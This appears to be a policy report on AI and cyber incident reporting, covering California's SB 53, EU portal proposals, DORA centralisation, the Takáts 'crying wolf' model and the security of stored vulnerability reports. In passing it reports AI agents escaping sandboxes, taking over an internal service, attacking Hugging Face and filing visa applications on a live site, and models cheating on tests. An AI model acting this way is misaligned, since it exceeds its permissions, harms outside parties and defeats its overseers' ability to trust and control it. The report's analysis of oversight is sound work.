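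With a better trigger, it would start to matter who receives the reports. On 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal service. By 16 July Hugging Face knew that a swarm of unidentified agents had attacked it. An office with both reports might have connected them. If one had gone to California and the other to the FBI, somebody would have had to forward one of them first. But the benefit by then would have been modest, because the attack was over and the companies made the connection themselves within four days.

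An earlier report could have achieved more. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw a model access the internet without authorisation. If California had required developers to report any such access during training or testing within the same 15 days, a report would have been due by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The emergency office would still have needed someone able to recognise the report's importance. Even OpenAI's responders, who had far more information in early July, restarted the tests.

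### Proposals for a better trigger

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much an event could teach the government and the public about AI risks. Possible reportable events include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. The theft of a model or a loss of control would be reportable even if it did no harm. This approach would cover many near misses, including the takeover that OpenAI discovered on 5 July.

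They also want the law to focus more on unreleased models. Developers are likely to be the first users of their most capable systems, and may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the emergency office periodic summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Arnold and Llerena warn, however, that a company can avoid reporting by assessing less if the law ties reporting to risk assessments without setting minimum requirements for them.

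OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. That would help with incidents that are missed because nobody looks for them. But OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The table applies each definition to three of the year's events.

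| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's proposal | Arnold and Llerena's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over a service inside OpenAI | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Agents hack Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Yes | Yes |
| A Claude model submits visa applications to a live government site | No | Probably not | Yes, as an unexpected event |

OpenAI's definition covers little beyond the incident that had embarrassed the company. It would not cover the kind of internal warning that came before the attack.

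Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said OpenAI's request could protect its lead because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra monitoring, though he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). The effect on competition is a limited concern while the law's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, but it would grow if California extended those duties to smaller firms.

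A more general objection is that a broad trigger would flood the recipient with reports, a problem familiar from other industries. "Unexpected behaviour" is an especially hard category to limit. METR has found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and the Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents. One test could generate hundreds of reports if each agent's misconduct counted separately, but only one if the whole test counted as a single incident. A workable law would have to specify how to count incidents, and none of the proposals does.

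Arnold and Llerena propose asking for less detail, less often, about less serious events. A developer would send a short notice for a broad class of incidents and a full report only for a narrow one. Most events could wait for a periodic report, which would leave engineers free to deal with the problem first, and companies could combine and anonymise some of the information. Regulators could revise the list of reportable events and drop a type of event once they understood it. For the few companies that build frontier models, this seems enough to keep the number of reports manageable. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) likewise treat the sorting of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape California's system for years.

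The number of reports would be harder to control if the law reached beyond frontier developers, as Matias and Zhang urge. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. SB 53 applies only to frontier models, so it could miss such an incident however much harm it did. But developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and no office could read a report on every mistake those tools make.

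Reports also need more detail than existing state laws require, which is little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena would give agencies the power to investigate and to ask, for example, how secure the sandbox was, how long the developer took to notice the problem and whether it had seen anything similar before. In OpenAI's case, a truthful answer to the last question would have mentioned the events of May, which the outside researchers had agreed not to examine.

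### What California has adopted

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and California had not changed its definition by early December 2026. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. These laws may give the state better information about developers, but they do not change what a developer must report.

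On 18 September, Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked state agencies for advice on widening the definition to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently disclosed. The resulting recommendations, published two months later and summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include broader incident reporting, independent testing during training and deployment, and a state power to shut down a model in an emergency. All of these would need new legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Until the legislature acts, a repeat of the Hugging Face attack would probably not be reportable in California.

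The White House has asked for more than California's law requires. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, a new federal task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Hoefer adds that three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. But no statute backs the demand for disclosure. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) said at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

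## Overlapping duties, duplicate filings and reporting fatigue

If the White House turns its demand for disclosure into a formal process, AI developers will have one more office to notify. Companies that report cyberattacks already face many such duties, and governments have devised three remedies: a common form, a single entry point and a single recipient. These mostly help the people who file reports, and by making filing easier they can add to the difficulties of the officials who read them.

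### How much the rules overlap

A report that the US Department of Homeland Security sent to Congress in September 2023 listed 45 cyber-reporting requirements at 22 federal agencies, and seven more that agencies had proposed. Most companies face only a few of these requirements. A hospital, for example, does not normally report to the nuclear regulator.

The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examines the overlap inside Homeland Security itself, where three agencies have each written a rule.

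| Agency | Who must report | Recipient and deadline | Status | Estimated cost to industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard | US-flagged ships, ports and offshore facilities | National Response Center, "without delay" | In force since July 2025 | $1.2 billion, period not stated |
| Transportation Security Administration | About 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators | CISA, 24 hours | Proposed; not final in June 2026 | $2.14 billion over 10 years |
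| CISA (under CIRCIA) | About 316,000 organisations | CISA, 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | Final rule pending | $1.4 billion over 11 years |

A company that runs a pipeline terminal at a port could fall under all three. The Coast Guard argued that its rule and CISA's have complementary but distinct purposes and declined to adopt CISA's definition of a reportable incident, so the company would also have to apply different tests to the same attack.

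The cost estimates for these rules cannot simply be added up to find the cost of the overlap, because the Coast Guard and transport figures include security plans and other protective measures that would cost money even if there were only one place to report. The Congressional Research Service could not establish how many facilities would face more than one rule, or whether harmonising the rules would sacrifice the benefits of reports tailored to a sector. It cites a July 2025 study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, in which industry participants said the government had made no progress on harmonisation. These comments show that companies are frustrated, but they do not measure how much the duplication costs them.

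European estimates are no more precise. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, is supposed to save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). But the package also covers privacy, cookie banners, data sharing and AI, so the total is a poor guide to savings on incident reports.

### A common form

Suppose a bank's payment system fails in five countries. Each regulator asks when the failure began, which services it affected and what caused it, but in its own words and file format. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, published a common format called FIRE (Format for Incident Reporting Exchange). FIRE defines each piece of information once, in a form computers can also read, and uses the same definitions for the first notice, later updates and the final report.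 The bank can reuse one description, and regulators can compare reports more easily.

Regulators can adopt all of FIRE, part of it or none. They also decide which failures companies must report and how quickly, so the bank still files five times. The bank also has to work out what each country requires. CISA expects companies under its own rule to spend more on working out the requirements than on reporting.

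A common form for AI incidents would need some AI-specific fields, such as which model was involved, what an agent had permission to do, and whether the developer had seen similar behaviour in tests. Regulators could agree on these fields without agreeing on what triggers a duty to report.

### A single entry point for the EU

The Digital Omnibus would also create a portal for incident reports, run by ENISA. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, gives the portal's principle as "report once, share many". According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the portal would take reports under six laws, which do not include the AI Act: NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the directive on critical entities, the Cyber Resilience Act (on the security of digital products) and eIDAS (on electronic identity).

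In the earlier example of an AI agent that deletes patient files, the Antwerp hospital could use the portal to notify both the cybersecurity and data protection authorities. It would still have to contact the AI authority separately, once that duty applies.

The portal would cost €6 million to build, plus €500,000 for each additional law, and would need eight staff to maintain it, according to the European Commission's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a presentation to national governments. ENISA would have 18 months after the law took effect to build the portal, and companies would then have to use it. The Commission could extend this deadline to 24 months if the portal proved unreliable.

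Submitting a single report does not remove the differences between the laws that require it. The hospital would still have to send an early warning within 24 hours under NIS2 and a notification within 72 hours under the GDPR, and each law would keep its own test of seriousness. Financial firms have warned that the portal won't necessarily simplify their obligations, according to *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net.

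DIGITALEUROPE, which lobbies for the digital industry, supports the portal. Its *Digital omnibus* (2026) also asks lawmakers to add the AI Act to it, require one template for every law and move towards a common 72-hour deadline for substantive reports. It argues that the current mix of deadlines makes companies file premature updates when they should be fixing the problem.

Adding the AI Act seems worth €500,000, if the Commission's estimate is right. DIGITALEUROPE's proposal to start the reporting clock only when a company has confirmed an incident has a bigger drawback. It would spare companies from reporting false alarms, but a company that took three weeks to confirm an attack would have no duty to report it during that time, when a CSIRT could help it and warn others. New York's 72-hour limit for AI incidents has the same weakness.

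### Why governments resisted the portal

In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the portal in their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They argued that a report is also a request for help, and that a portal between companies and national CSIRTs could slow the response. The CSIRTs know their sectors and have spent years earning companies' trust, they wrote. They also argued that most organisations operate in only one or a few member states and would gain little from an EU-wide system, and they worried that attackers might target the portal.

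One proposal is an ENISA website that would show a company when, where and how to report, link to the right national form, and store nothing about the incident. This might save the company some legal research, but the company would still have to make every filing.

CENTR (2026), the association of registries that run national internet domains, prefers a portal in each country to a single EU portal. Its members are critical infrastructure and deal with their national authorities regularly, often several times over one incident, to send the warning, notification and final report. CENTR argues that an EU portal is designed as if these exchanges were a single piece of paperwork. It also points out that under NIS2, DORA and the GDPR, a European company usually answers to the country where it is established. The companies that have to report in many countries are mostly from outside the EU, so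 they would gain the most from an EU portal.

CENTR acknowledges that national portals would not fix the inconsistent deadlines. NIS2's recitals already encourage countries to set them up, but few have.

The Commission answers that the portal would only pass on reports, and that companies and authorities could still talk directly. Existing national platforms could connect to it, and it would not need to store reports centrally. This meets much of the objection, because a CSIRT that receives a forwarded report can still phone the hospital. But a hospital that has only used a portal may not know whom to phone, and neither the Commission nor its critics offer evidence on how portals affect trust.

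CENTR's argument about where companies report is weaker for AI. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, even a small Belgian company would have to report in every country where its program caused a serious incident. The company would also have fewer long-standing relationships with regulators to lose, since several countries set up their AI authorities late. The largest developers would gain less from adding the AI Act to the portal, because they already report to one body, the AI Office, about their most capable models.

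### Where the proposal stands

EU laws of this kind need the agreement of the European Parliament and of national governments, which meet in the Council. The Council had planned to settle its position in June 2026 but dropped the item after eight governments led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council reached a position on 21 October and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Under that position, a national entry point in each member state and an EU information point would replace the EU portal, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Council also wants rules to make notifications more uniform and to handle incidents that cross borders.

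This is close to what CENTR wanted, and it would help the Antwerp hospital about as much as an EU portal would, but it would do less for a company that has to report in several countries. It could also cost more. The Commission estimated in its presentation that a national platform for two or three laws would cost between €150,000 and €1.5 million, possibly more, and need two to four staff. If all 27 countries built one, they would spend roughly €4 million to €40 million in total and need 54 to 108 staff. The Commission was defending its own proposal when it gave these figures, and countries that already have a platform would spend less.

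The Parliament has not yet agreed on its position, and negotiations between the two institutions cannot start until it does. CENTR reported in July that the Parliament's draft still included an EU portal. In early December the Parliament's internal talks were on hold because of disagreements within its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv. Even if the two institutions reached a deal early in 2027, a portal built on the Commission's timetable would probably not open before the second half of 2028. By then the AI Act's reporting duties for hiring, credit scoring and similar uses should have been in force for months.

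### One recipient: the DORA study

DORA required the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets to examine whether financial companies should report serious technical failures and cyberattacks to a single EU hub. Their *Report on the feasibility for further centralisation of reporting*, published in January 2025, compares three degrees of centralisation.

Under the existing arrangement, a bank reports to its national supervisor, which passes the report to the ESAs and other authorities. In the "data-sharing" model, the bank would still report to its national supervisor, but a shared system would automatically distribute the report to everyone entitled to it. In the fully centralised model, the bank would report directly to the EU hub. National supervisors would read the report there and remain responsible for following up with the bank.

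| | Existing arrangement | Data sharing | EU hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | €11.7 million | €9.3 million | €9.5 million |
| Annual running cost | €2.34 million | €1.86 million | €1.9 million |
| Feasible from | January 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |

The ESAs considered these costs similar. The running costs add no separate evidence, because the ESAs assumed they would be a fixed share of each system's building cost, which works out at 20%.

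Supervisors had already paid for the existing arrangement because DORA required it to be working by January 2025. It would have been the most expensive choice if nothing had been built yet, but replacing it with a hub would mean spending another €9.5 million to save €440,000 a year, which would take more than 20 years to pay off. Data sharing was better value because supervisors could add it to the systems they already had.

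These figures cover only what authorities spend, so they leave out any savings for companies. A banking group that now reports the same failure to several supervisors might save a good deal of work with a hub, but only if DORA's rules changed to let one combined report cover several countries.

The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) concluded that a hub was feasible and could speed up the response to cross-border incidents. However, the money already spent greatly reduced its advantages, and national supervisors would still need their own systems for follow-up. The ESAs thought a hub would be more worthwhile if it also took reports from outside the financial sector.

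The study suggests that timing matters when deciding whether to centralise AI incident reporting. National authorities have until December 2027 to prepare for most reports under Article 73. If each one builds its own system first, anyone who later proposes a central one will have to weigh the same kinds of costs and benefits as the ESAs did. A single recipient would still have to consult specialists, such as medicines regulators.

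### Fatigue among filers, overload among readers

Companies get tired of reporting when they have to describe the same event many times, and officials become overloaded when too many reports reach the same office. Either problem can occur without the other. Once every rule applies, twelve public bodies would be entitled to a report on the deleted patient files. That would be a lot of work for the hospitals and the developer in the middle of an emergency, but each body would receive only a few documents. A bank that sends one agency a short form about every slightly odd payment may barely notice the effort, even though the agency receives more forms than it can handle.

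Most of the evidence for reporting fatigue comes from complaints by companies, which would want fewer duties even if they weren't fatigued. Reports that arrive late or get worse as their number grows would be better evidence. The closest test so far is drug companies, which file enormous numbers of side-effect reports in the EU and still send most of them on time. Large companies with specialised staff can apparently keep up, at least with deadlines. A small hospital might not be able to, and the six governments that opposed the EU portal said incident reporting was already a significant burden for small and medium-sized firms.

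The three remedies also differ in how they affect the people who read the reports. A common form makes reports quicker to compare. A single recipient can save several agencies from each reading the same report. A single entry point does neither by itself, and it could increase the number of reports, because a cautious company will probably notify an extra authority if that only means ticking another box.

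### The "crying wolf" model

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) uses the example of money laundering to explain how fines can cause reporting overload. American banks must send the government a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like it might involve crime. A bank can face a heavy fine for failing to report a transaction later shown to be laundering, but it faces no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

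The bank in the model can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it an imperfect clue about whether the money is being laundered. It then decides whether to file a report. The report is too short to convey everything the bank knows, so the government sees only whether the bank filed one. The government investigates, and fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering and that the bank's clue is right 90% of the time. Monitoring costs $10 per transfer and a report costs $50. The government has a 10% chance of uncovering laundering in an unreported transfer. (In the full model the government adjusts how hard it investigates, but holding this constant makes the bank's choice easier to follow.)

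If the bank monitors, 108 transfers look suspicious, of which 9 are laundering and 99 are innocent. The other 892 look clean, although one of them is laundering too. The size of the fine determines what the bank does.

| Fine for missing a case | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 transfers | Laundering cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $17,000 | Does not monitor or report | 0 | 0 |
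| About $17,000 to $446,000 | Reports what looks suspicious | 108 | 9, or 1 in 12 |
| Above $446,000 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 10, or 1 in 100 |

The lower limit is the fine at which monitoring pays for itself. Monitoring 1,000 transfers and reporting the suspicious ones costs the bank $15,400. Without monitoring, the bank can expect to pay one fine, because the government uncovers one of the ten cases. With monitoring, it misses only one case and can expect to pay a tenth of a fine. Monitoring is worthwhile if nine tenths of the fine exceeds $15,400.

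The transfers that look clean determine the upper limit on the fine. Each has a 1 in 892 chance of being laundering, and the government would uncover it only one time in ten, so the expected fine for not reporting one is the full fine divided by 8,920. Once the full fine exceeds $446,000, the expected fine exceeds the $50 cost of a report, and it is cheaper to report the transfer than to leave it out.

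Reporting every transfer catches one more laundering case than selective reporting does, but the government can no longer tell which transfers to investigate. If all 1,000 transfers are reported, it learns no more than if none were.

Takáts concludes that if the government investigates harder because laundering has become more harmful, a smaller fine is enough to keep the bank honest, since it is more likely to get caught. In the example, doubling the government's chance of uncovering laundering would halve both limits. Raising fines and investigating harder at the same time, as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, could therefore backfire.

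His remedies are lower fines, a temporary exemption from fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee would make banks consider that every weak report reduces the value of the others.

In the model, making reporting too easy could also be a risk. If software cut the cost of a report from $50 to $1, a bank that monitored its transfers would report all of them once the fine passed about $8,900. But monitoring would not pay for itself until the fine passed $11,000, so no fine would produce selective reporting. A portal for cyber incidents would also lower the cost of a report, but by much less, since the company still has to find out what happened.

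### Evidence from banks and data breaches

The American data that Takáts collected fit his model. Fines and related payments rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports filed by banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,400 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 44,500 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The Treasury agency that receives the reports complained of "defensive filing" by institutions that reported transactions whether or not they were suspicious.

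This falls well short of proof. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001, and Takáts counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence. Reports may also have helped solve crimes that ended in other charges. His comparison depends on laundering having stayed roughly constant, which nobody can measure well.

Italian evidence suggests the opposite, at least for moderate pressure. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after inspections, using other banks as a control. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities took action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. These banks may have been reporting too little before, which would fit Takáts's model, in which banks need some pressure to report at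 all. Together, the two studies suggest that pressure helps up to a certain level, but neither identifies that level.

When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, it required companies to report most breaches of personal data to a regulator and allowed fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for failing to report. In its review of the first year, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office counted about 14,000 breach reports, up from about 3,300 in the year to March 2018. It had closed more than 12,000 of the cases, and about 82% of these required no action from the organisation.

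The duty to report was new for most companies, so the numbers would have risen even with small fines, and the rise does not necessarily mean that companies were reporting too much. A report that needs no action may still be useful, because the company may already have fixed the problem. Broader reporting also seems to have helped in the American states that closed their loophole for encrypted data, although officials did not necessarily learn more from each notice.

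EU lawmakers appear to think that regulators receive too many notices of minor breaches. The Commission proposed requiring companies to report only breaches likely to pose a high risk to people, and giving them 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The Council's version also includes longer deadlines and a review of which breaches to report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026).

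### Whether AI reports would have the same problem

Developers of the most advanced models are less likely than banks to cry wolf. Takáts described banks as "honest informants" because they report their customers' crimes. A developer reports its own product's failures, which can lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and an investigation. These consequences are far more serious than the work of filling in a form. In Takáts's model, a higher cost of reporting means that it takes a larger fine to get any reports and a much larger one to cause a flood.

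By that reasoning, California is more likely to receive too few reports than too many. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models. Defensive filing is therefore more plausible in the EU.

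Reports are also easier to interpret when there are few filers. In the model, a bank cannot explain on a short form how suspicious a transaction is. With only a handful of developers, an official can ask one for more details, as the Commission did with OpenAI and Anthropic. This only works if the authority has enough people who understand the answers.

A broad reporting trigger could still overload the recipient. Developers increasingly use software to monitor their agents, and the same software could draft a report each time it raised an alert. Filing would then take almost no effort, and lawyers might prefer to report everything. Takáts's reporting fee would discourage this, but it would also discourage reports of near misses, which are the most likely to arrive before anyone is hurt. Short notices for minor events, as Arnold and Llerena propose, and a rule that counts one test or one underlying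 fault as one incident would reduce the volume of reporting without a fee.

Providers of high-risk systems under Article 73 look more like banks. There will be many more of them, selling programs for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, and they will often be unsure whether their software caused a particular harm. An unsure company may decide that filing an unnecessary report is safer than failing to file a required one, especially if its first report leads only to an acknowledgement. Any surge in reports would go to national authorities, some of which are still new.

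No figures exist yet to test these predictions. California's first annual summary, due in 2027, may show how much a few large developers report under a narrow trigger. Article 73 is unlikely to produce comparable numbers before 2028.

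## Keeping collected reports and vulnerabilities secure

The reports that help a regulator most are early and detailed, which also makes them useful to criminals and spies. The harm from a leak depends on what the report contains and how long that information stays dangerous, while the number of offices holding a copy largely determines how likely a leak is.

### What a thief could use

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break in. Until the maker releases a fix and customers install it, everyone who runs the software is exposed. Someone who steals a single vulnerability report may be able to attack thousands of organisations without having to find the flaw themselves. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) notes that information about flaws in widely used products "can be sold at high prices on the black market".

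Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed in 2015 that an intruder had read its private list of bugs. The intruder saw 185 unpublished entries, of which 53 described severe security flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of those, but it believed the intruder had used at least one of the others to attack Firefox users.

An AI incident report may describe a flaw of the same kind, for instance in the sandbox that confines an agent. It may also contain material that cyber reports usually lack. If a user gets past a chatbot's safeguards with a particular wording and obtains instructions for making a toxin, a full report would include that wording and perhaps the instructions. A report on an unreleased model might reveal what the model can do and how the developer trained it, which would interest competitors and foreign governments. Transcripts can also contain personal data, such as the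 patient files in the hospital example.

Some information in AI incident reports stays dangerous for much longer than details of a software flaw, which are of little use to attackers once users have installed the fix. A prompt that one developer has blocked may still work on another developer's model, and no update can make a recipe for a toxin harmless. Holding back details until a fix exists therefore suits some AI reports but not others.

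### The Cyber Resilience Act platform

The EU now has a reporting system designed with this danger in mind. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products "with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw in their product within 24 hours of learning that a malicious actor has exploited it. They must also report severe incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into their updates. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the duty covers products already on the market, but not exploitation that the manufacturer knew about before that date.

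The manufacturer reports the details of an exploited flaw in stages. Within 24 hours, it need only give notice of the flaw and list the countries where it knows the product is on sale. By 72 hours, it must add the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and any steps that users can take. It must submit a final report, including the flaw's severity and impact, 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The law therefore never requires a manufacturer to submit complete attack instructions while users have no fix or workaround, although a careless company might include them.

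Manufacturers submit each report through a single platform run by ENISA, selecting the CSIRT of the country where they make most of their cybersecurity decisions. ENISA normally sees the report at the same time as that CSIRT. The CSIRT then forwards it to its counterparts in every other country where the product is sold, and gives its market surveillance authority the information it needs. Most such products are sold throughout the EU, so a typical report could reach 28 bodies (27 national teams and ENISA), not counting market surveillance authorities.

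The first CSIRT can delay forwarding all or part of a report for the reasons set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026).

| Reason for delay | When the delay ends |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer expects to provide a fix or workaround within 72 hours | After 72 hours, if none has appeared |
| The report contains enough information to build an attack | When a fix or workaround is available |
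| Other teams can protect users with only part of the report | When a fix or workaround is available |
| The CSIRT is mediating between the manufacturer and the people who found the flaw | When the delay is no longer necessary and they consent to disclosure |
| The receiving team has suffered an attack or cannot keep secrets | When it has recovered or corrected the problem |
| An attack has compromised the platform | When ENISA confirms that the platform is secure again |

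To rely on any of the first four reasons, the CSIRT must also conclude that the risk of sharing the report outweighs the benefit and that ordinary restrictions on handling it would not be enough.

ENISA's own access is harder to restrict. The manufacturer has to indicate in its 72-hour report that particularly exceptional circumstances apply, for example that attackers seem to have exploited the flaw in only one country. ENISA then receives only an outline of the product and the attack. If the outline suggests a danger to the whole EU market, ENISA can recommend that the CSIRT release the rest, but cannot order it to.

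These delays carry a risk because somebody is already exploiting every flaw recorded in the system. Secrecy keeps other attackers from learning about a flaw, but it does not stop the first attacker and may leave defenders in other countries uninformed. A delay for the second reason in the table has no time limit. If a fix took three months, a hospital in another country could spend that time running software that its own CSIRT did not know was under attack. The CSIRT delaying the report can reduce this risk by sharing enough for others to protect themselves. The fifth reason is also sensible, but it means that users in the country with the least secure CSIRT may be the last to get help.

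### The objection of 2023

Security experts opposed the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty while the Act was still a proposal. In June 2023, a group of civil society organisations warned in EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023) that dozens of government agencies might hold real-time databases of unfixed flaws. That October, 56 experts from organisations including Google, Panasonic and Citizen Lab made the same argument in a second letter, according to the digital rights group EFF, which signed it.

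The second letter, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), described three dangers. Governments might use the flaws for spying. Thieves might steal information about them, and even without full technical details, a skilled person who knew that a flaw existed could work out the rest. Manufacturers might also become less willing to hear from independent researchers if they had to notify governments of each discovery. The experts asked lawmakers to drop the duty or make four changes to it.

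| Request | Final law |
|---|---|
| Forbid agencies to use or share reported flaws for intelligence, surveillance or attacks | The articles on reporting contain no such ban |
| Require a report only once a fix is public, within 72 hours | The 24-hour deadline remains, but CSIRTs can delay forwarding and the fullest report comes after a fix |
| Exempt flaws exploited only in good-faith research | Adopted |
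| Use the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, as a baseline | The reporting articles protect coordinated disclosure but do not cite the standard |

The exemption for researchers addresses the third danger fairly well. The power to delay and a requirement to share information about unfixed flaws only with those who need to know both reduce the second. Reporting only after a fix would have protected the information better against theft, but it would have defeated much of the law's purpose, since a CSIRT cannot warn anyone about an attack it learns of afterwards. Lawmakers conceded least on the first danger. A ban on intelligence use would not have delayed any warnings, and the experts pointed out that almost no member state had transparent oversight that would reveal misuse.

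### How the launch went

ENISA opened the platform on 11 September 2026, the day the duty took effect. According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, ENISA had published the list of national CSIRTs only a week earlier and the platform's web address only the day before, so companies could not rehearse on the live system.

Companies cannot connect their own software to the first version of ENISA's CRA Single Reporting Platform, so somebody has to type each report into a web form (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The platform works only in English and does not yet accept voluntary reports, including those about near misses. A company that chooses the wrong CSIRT may have to file again.

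In its October guidance, ENISA also acknowledged that the platform's countdown can mark a 72-hour report as overdue too early, because it allows 48 hours from the first filing. This is mostly a nuisance, but an outage would be more serious. ENISA tells manufacturers to wait until the platform is working again, and to contact their CSIRT directly if the matter is urgent, though they must still file on the platform later.

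National CSIRTs and selected manufacturers took part in security tests before the launch, and users must log in with more than a password. If an attacker gets in, the Act requires ENISA to tell the CSIRTs and the Commission without undue delay. Article 16 does not mention notifying the manufacturers whose reports leaked, although they would have the most reason to release a fix quickly.

ComplexDiscovery noted shortly before the launch that regulators may also be unable to fine companies that fail to report before 11 December 2027, because the Act's article on penalties is not among the provisions that take effect early. For the first fifteen months of the reporting duty, companies that distrust the platform may therefore have little to lose by not reporting.

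### A break-in at CISA

CISA, the agency that will receive American cyber incident reports under CIRCIA, has already had a breach of a system used to collect sensitive information. From 23 to 26 January 2024, an intruder had access to its Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which chemical plants used to submit surveys of the dangerous substances they held, assessments of their weak points and plans for protecting their sites. The intruder got in through a flaw in a remote-access product made by Ivanti. CISA had issued an alert about the flaw only days earlier, according to SecurityWeek's *Personal and Chemical Facility Information Potentially Accessed in CISA Hack*.

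CISA (2024) wrote to the companies on 20 June, almost five months later. It had found no evidence that the intruder copied anything, but the intruder might have seen the surveys, assessments, plans, user accounts and personal details that plants had submitted so that the government could vet their staff. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agency could not rule out theft and had notified organisations representing more than 100,000 people.

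Encryption probably limited the damage, as CISA said it had encrypted the files and the intruder did not have access to the keys. Deleting files could have limited it further. Congress had let the legal authority for the chemical security programme expire in July 2023, so by the time of the attack CISA had spent six months storing detailed plans for a programme it could no longer enforce.

The attack may have involved a second system. CISA took two systems offline afterwards, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. In March 2025, US senator Grassley was still pursuing reports of a breach at what is now called CISA Gateway, which could have exposed critical information about how American infrastructure operates (Grassley, 2025). CISA is a specialist cybersecurity agency and knew about the flaw, so an AI authority with less expertise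 could hardly count on doing better.

### Flaws that governments collect for themselves

A reporting system can also reveal flaws to a government that wants to exploit them. Rules that took effect in China in September 2021 gave companies two days to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. This duty was much broader than the EU's, which covers only flaws that attackers have already exploited. The ministry could therefore learn of a flaw before anyone else outside the company.

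*Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that the ministry shared reported flaws with other bodies, and that an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, had access. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the new rules probably helped explain why hackers based in China were using more previously unknown flaws.

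This evidence shows that Chinese intelligence had the opportunity to use the reports. It does not connect any report to an attack, and hackers could have found more flaws on their own over the same period. But the opportunity alone may be enough to make a company disclose less. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a leak from its early-warning programme for security firms had helped hackers attack its SharePoint software. Microsoft then stopped sending sample attack code to participating firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, so the reporting rule led Microsoft to share less with Chinese defenders.

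Unlike China, the EU has independent courts, and its reporting duty is narrower. But several member states have capable intelligence services, and the Cyber Resilience Act leaves it to national law to prevent them from accessing the reports.

### The stock of unfixed flaws at Anthropic

AI developers may now hold the largest collections of unfixed software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in widely used software and gives security researchers access to them for the same purpose. By 2 November 2026, the models had identified 37,966 candidate flaws. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629.

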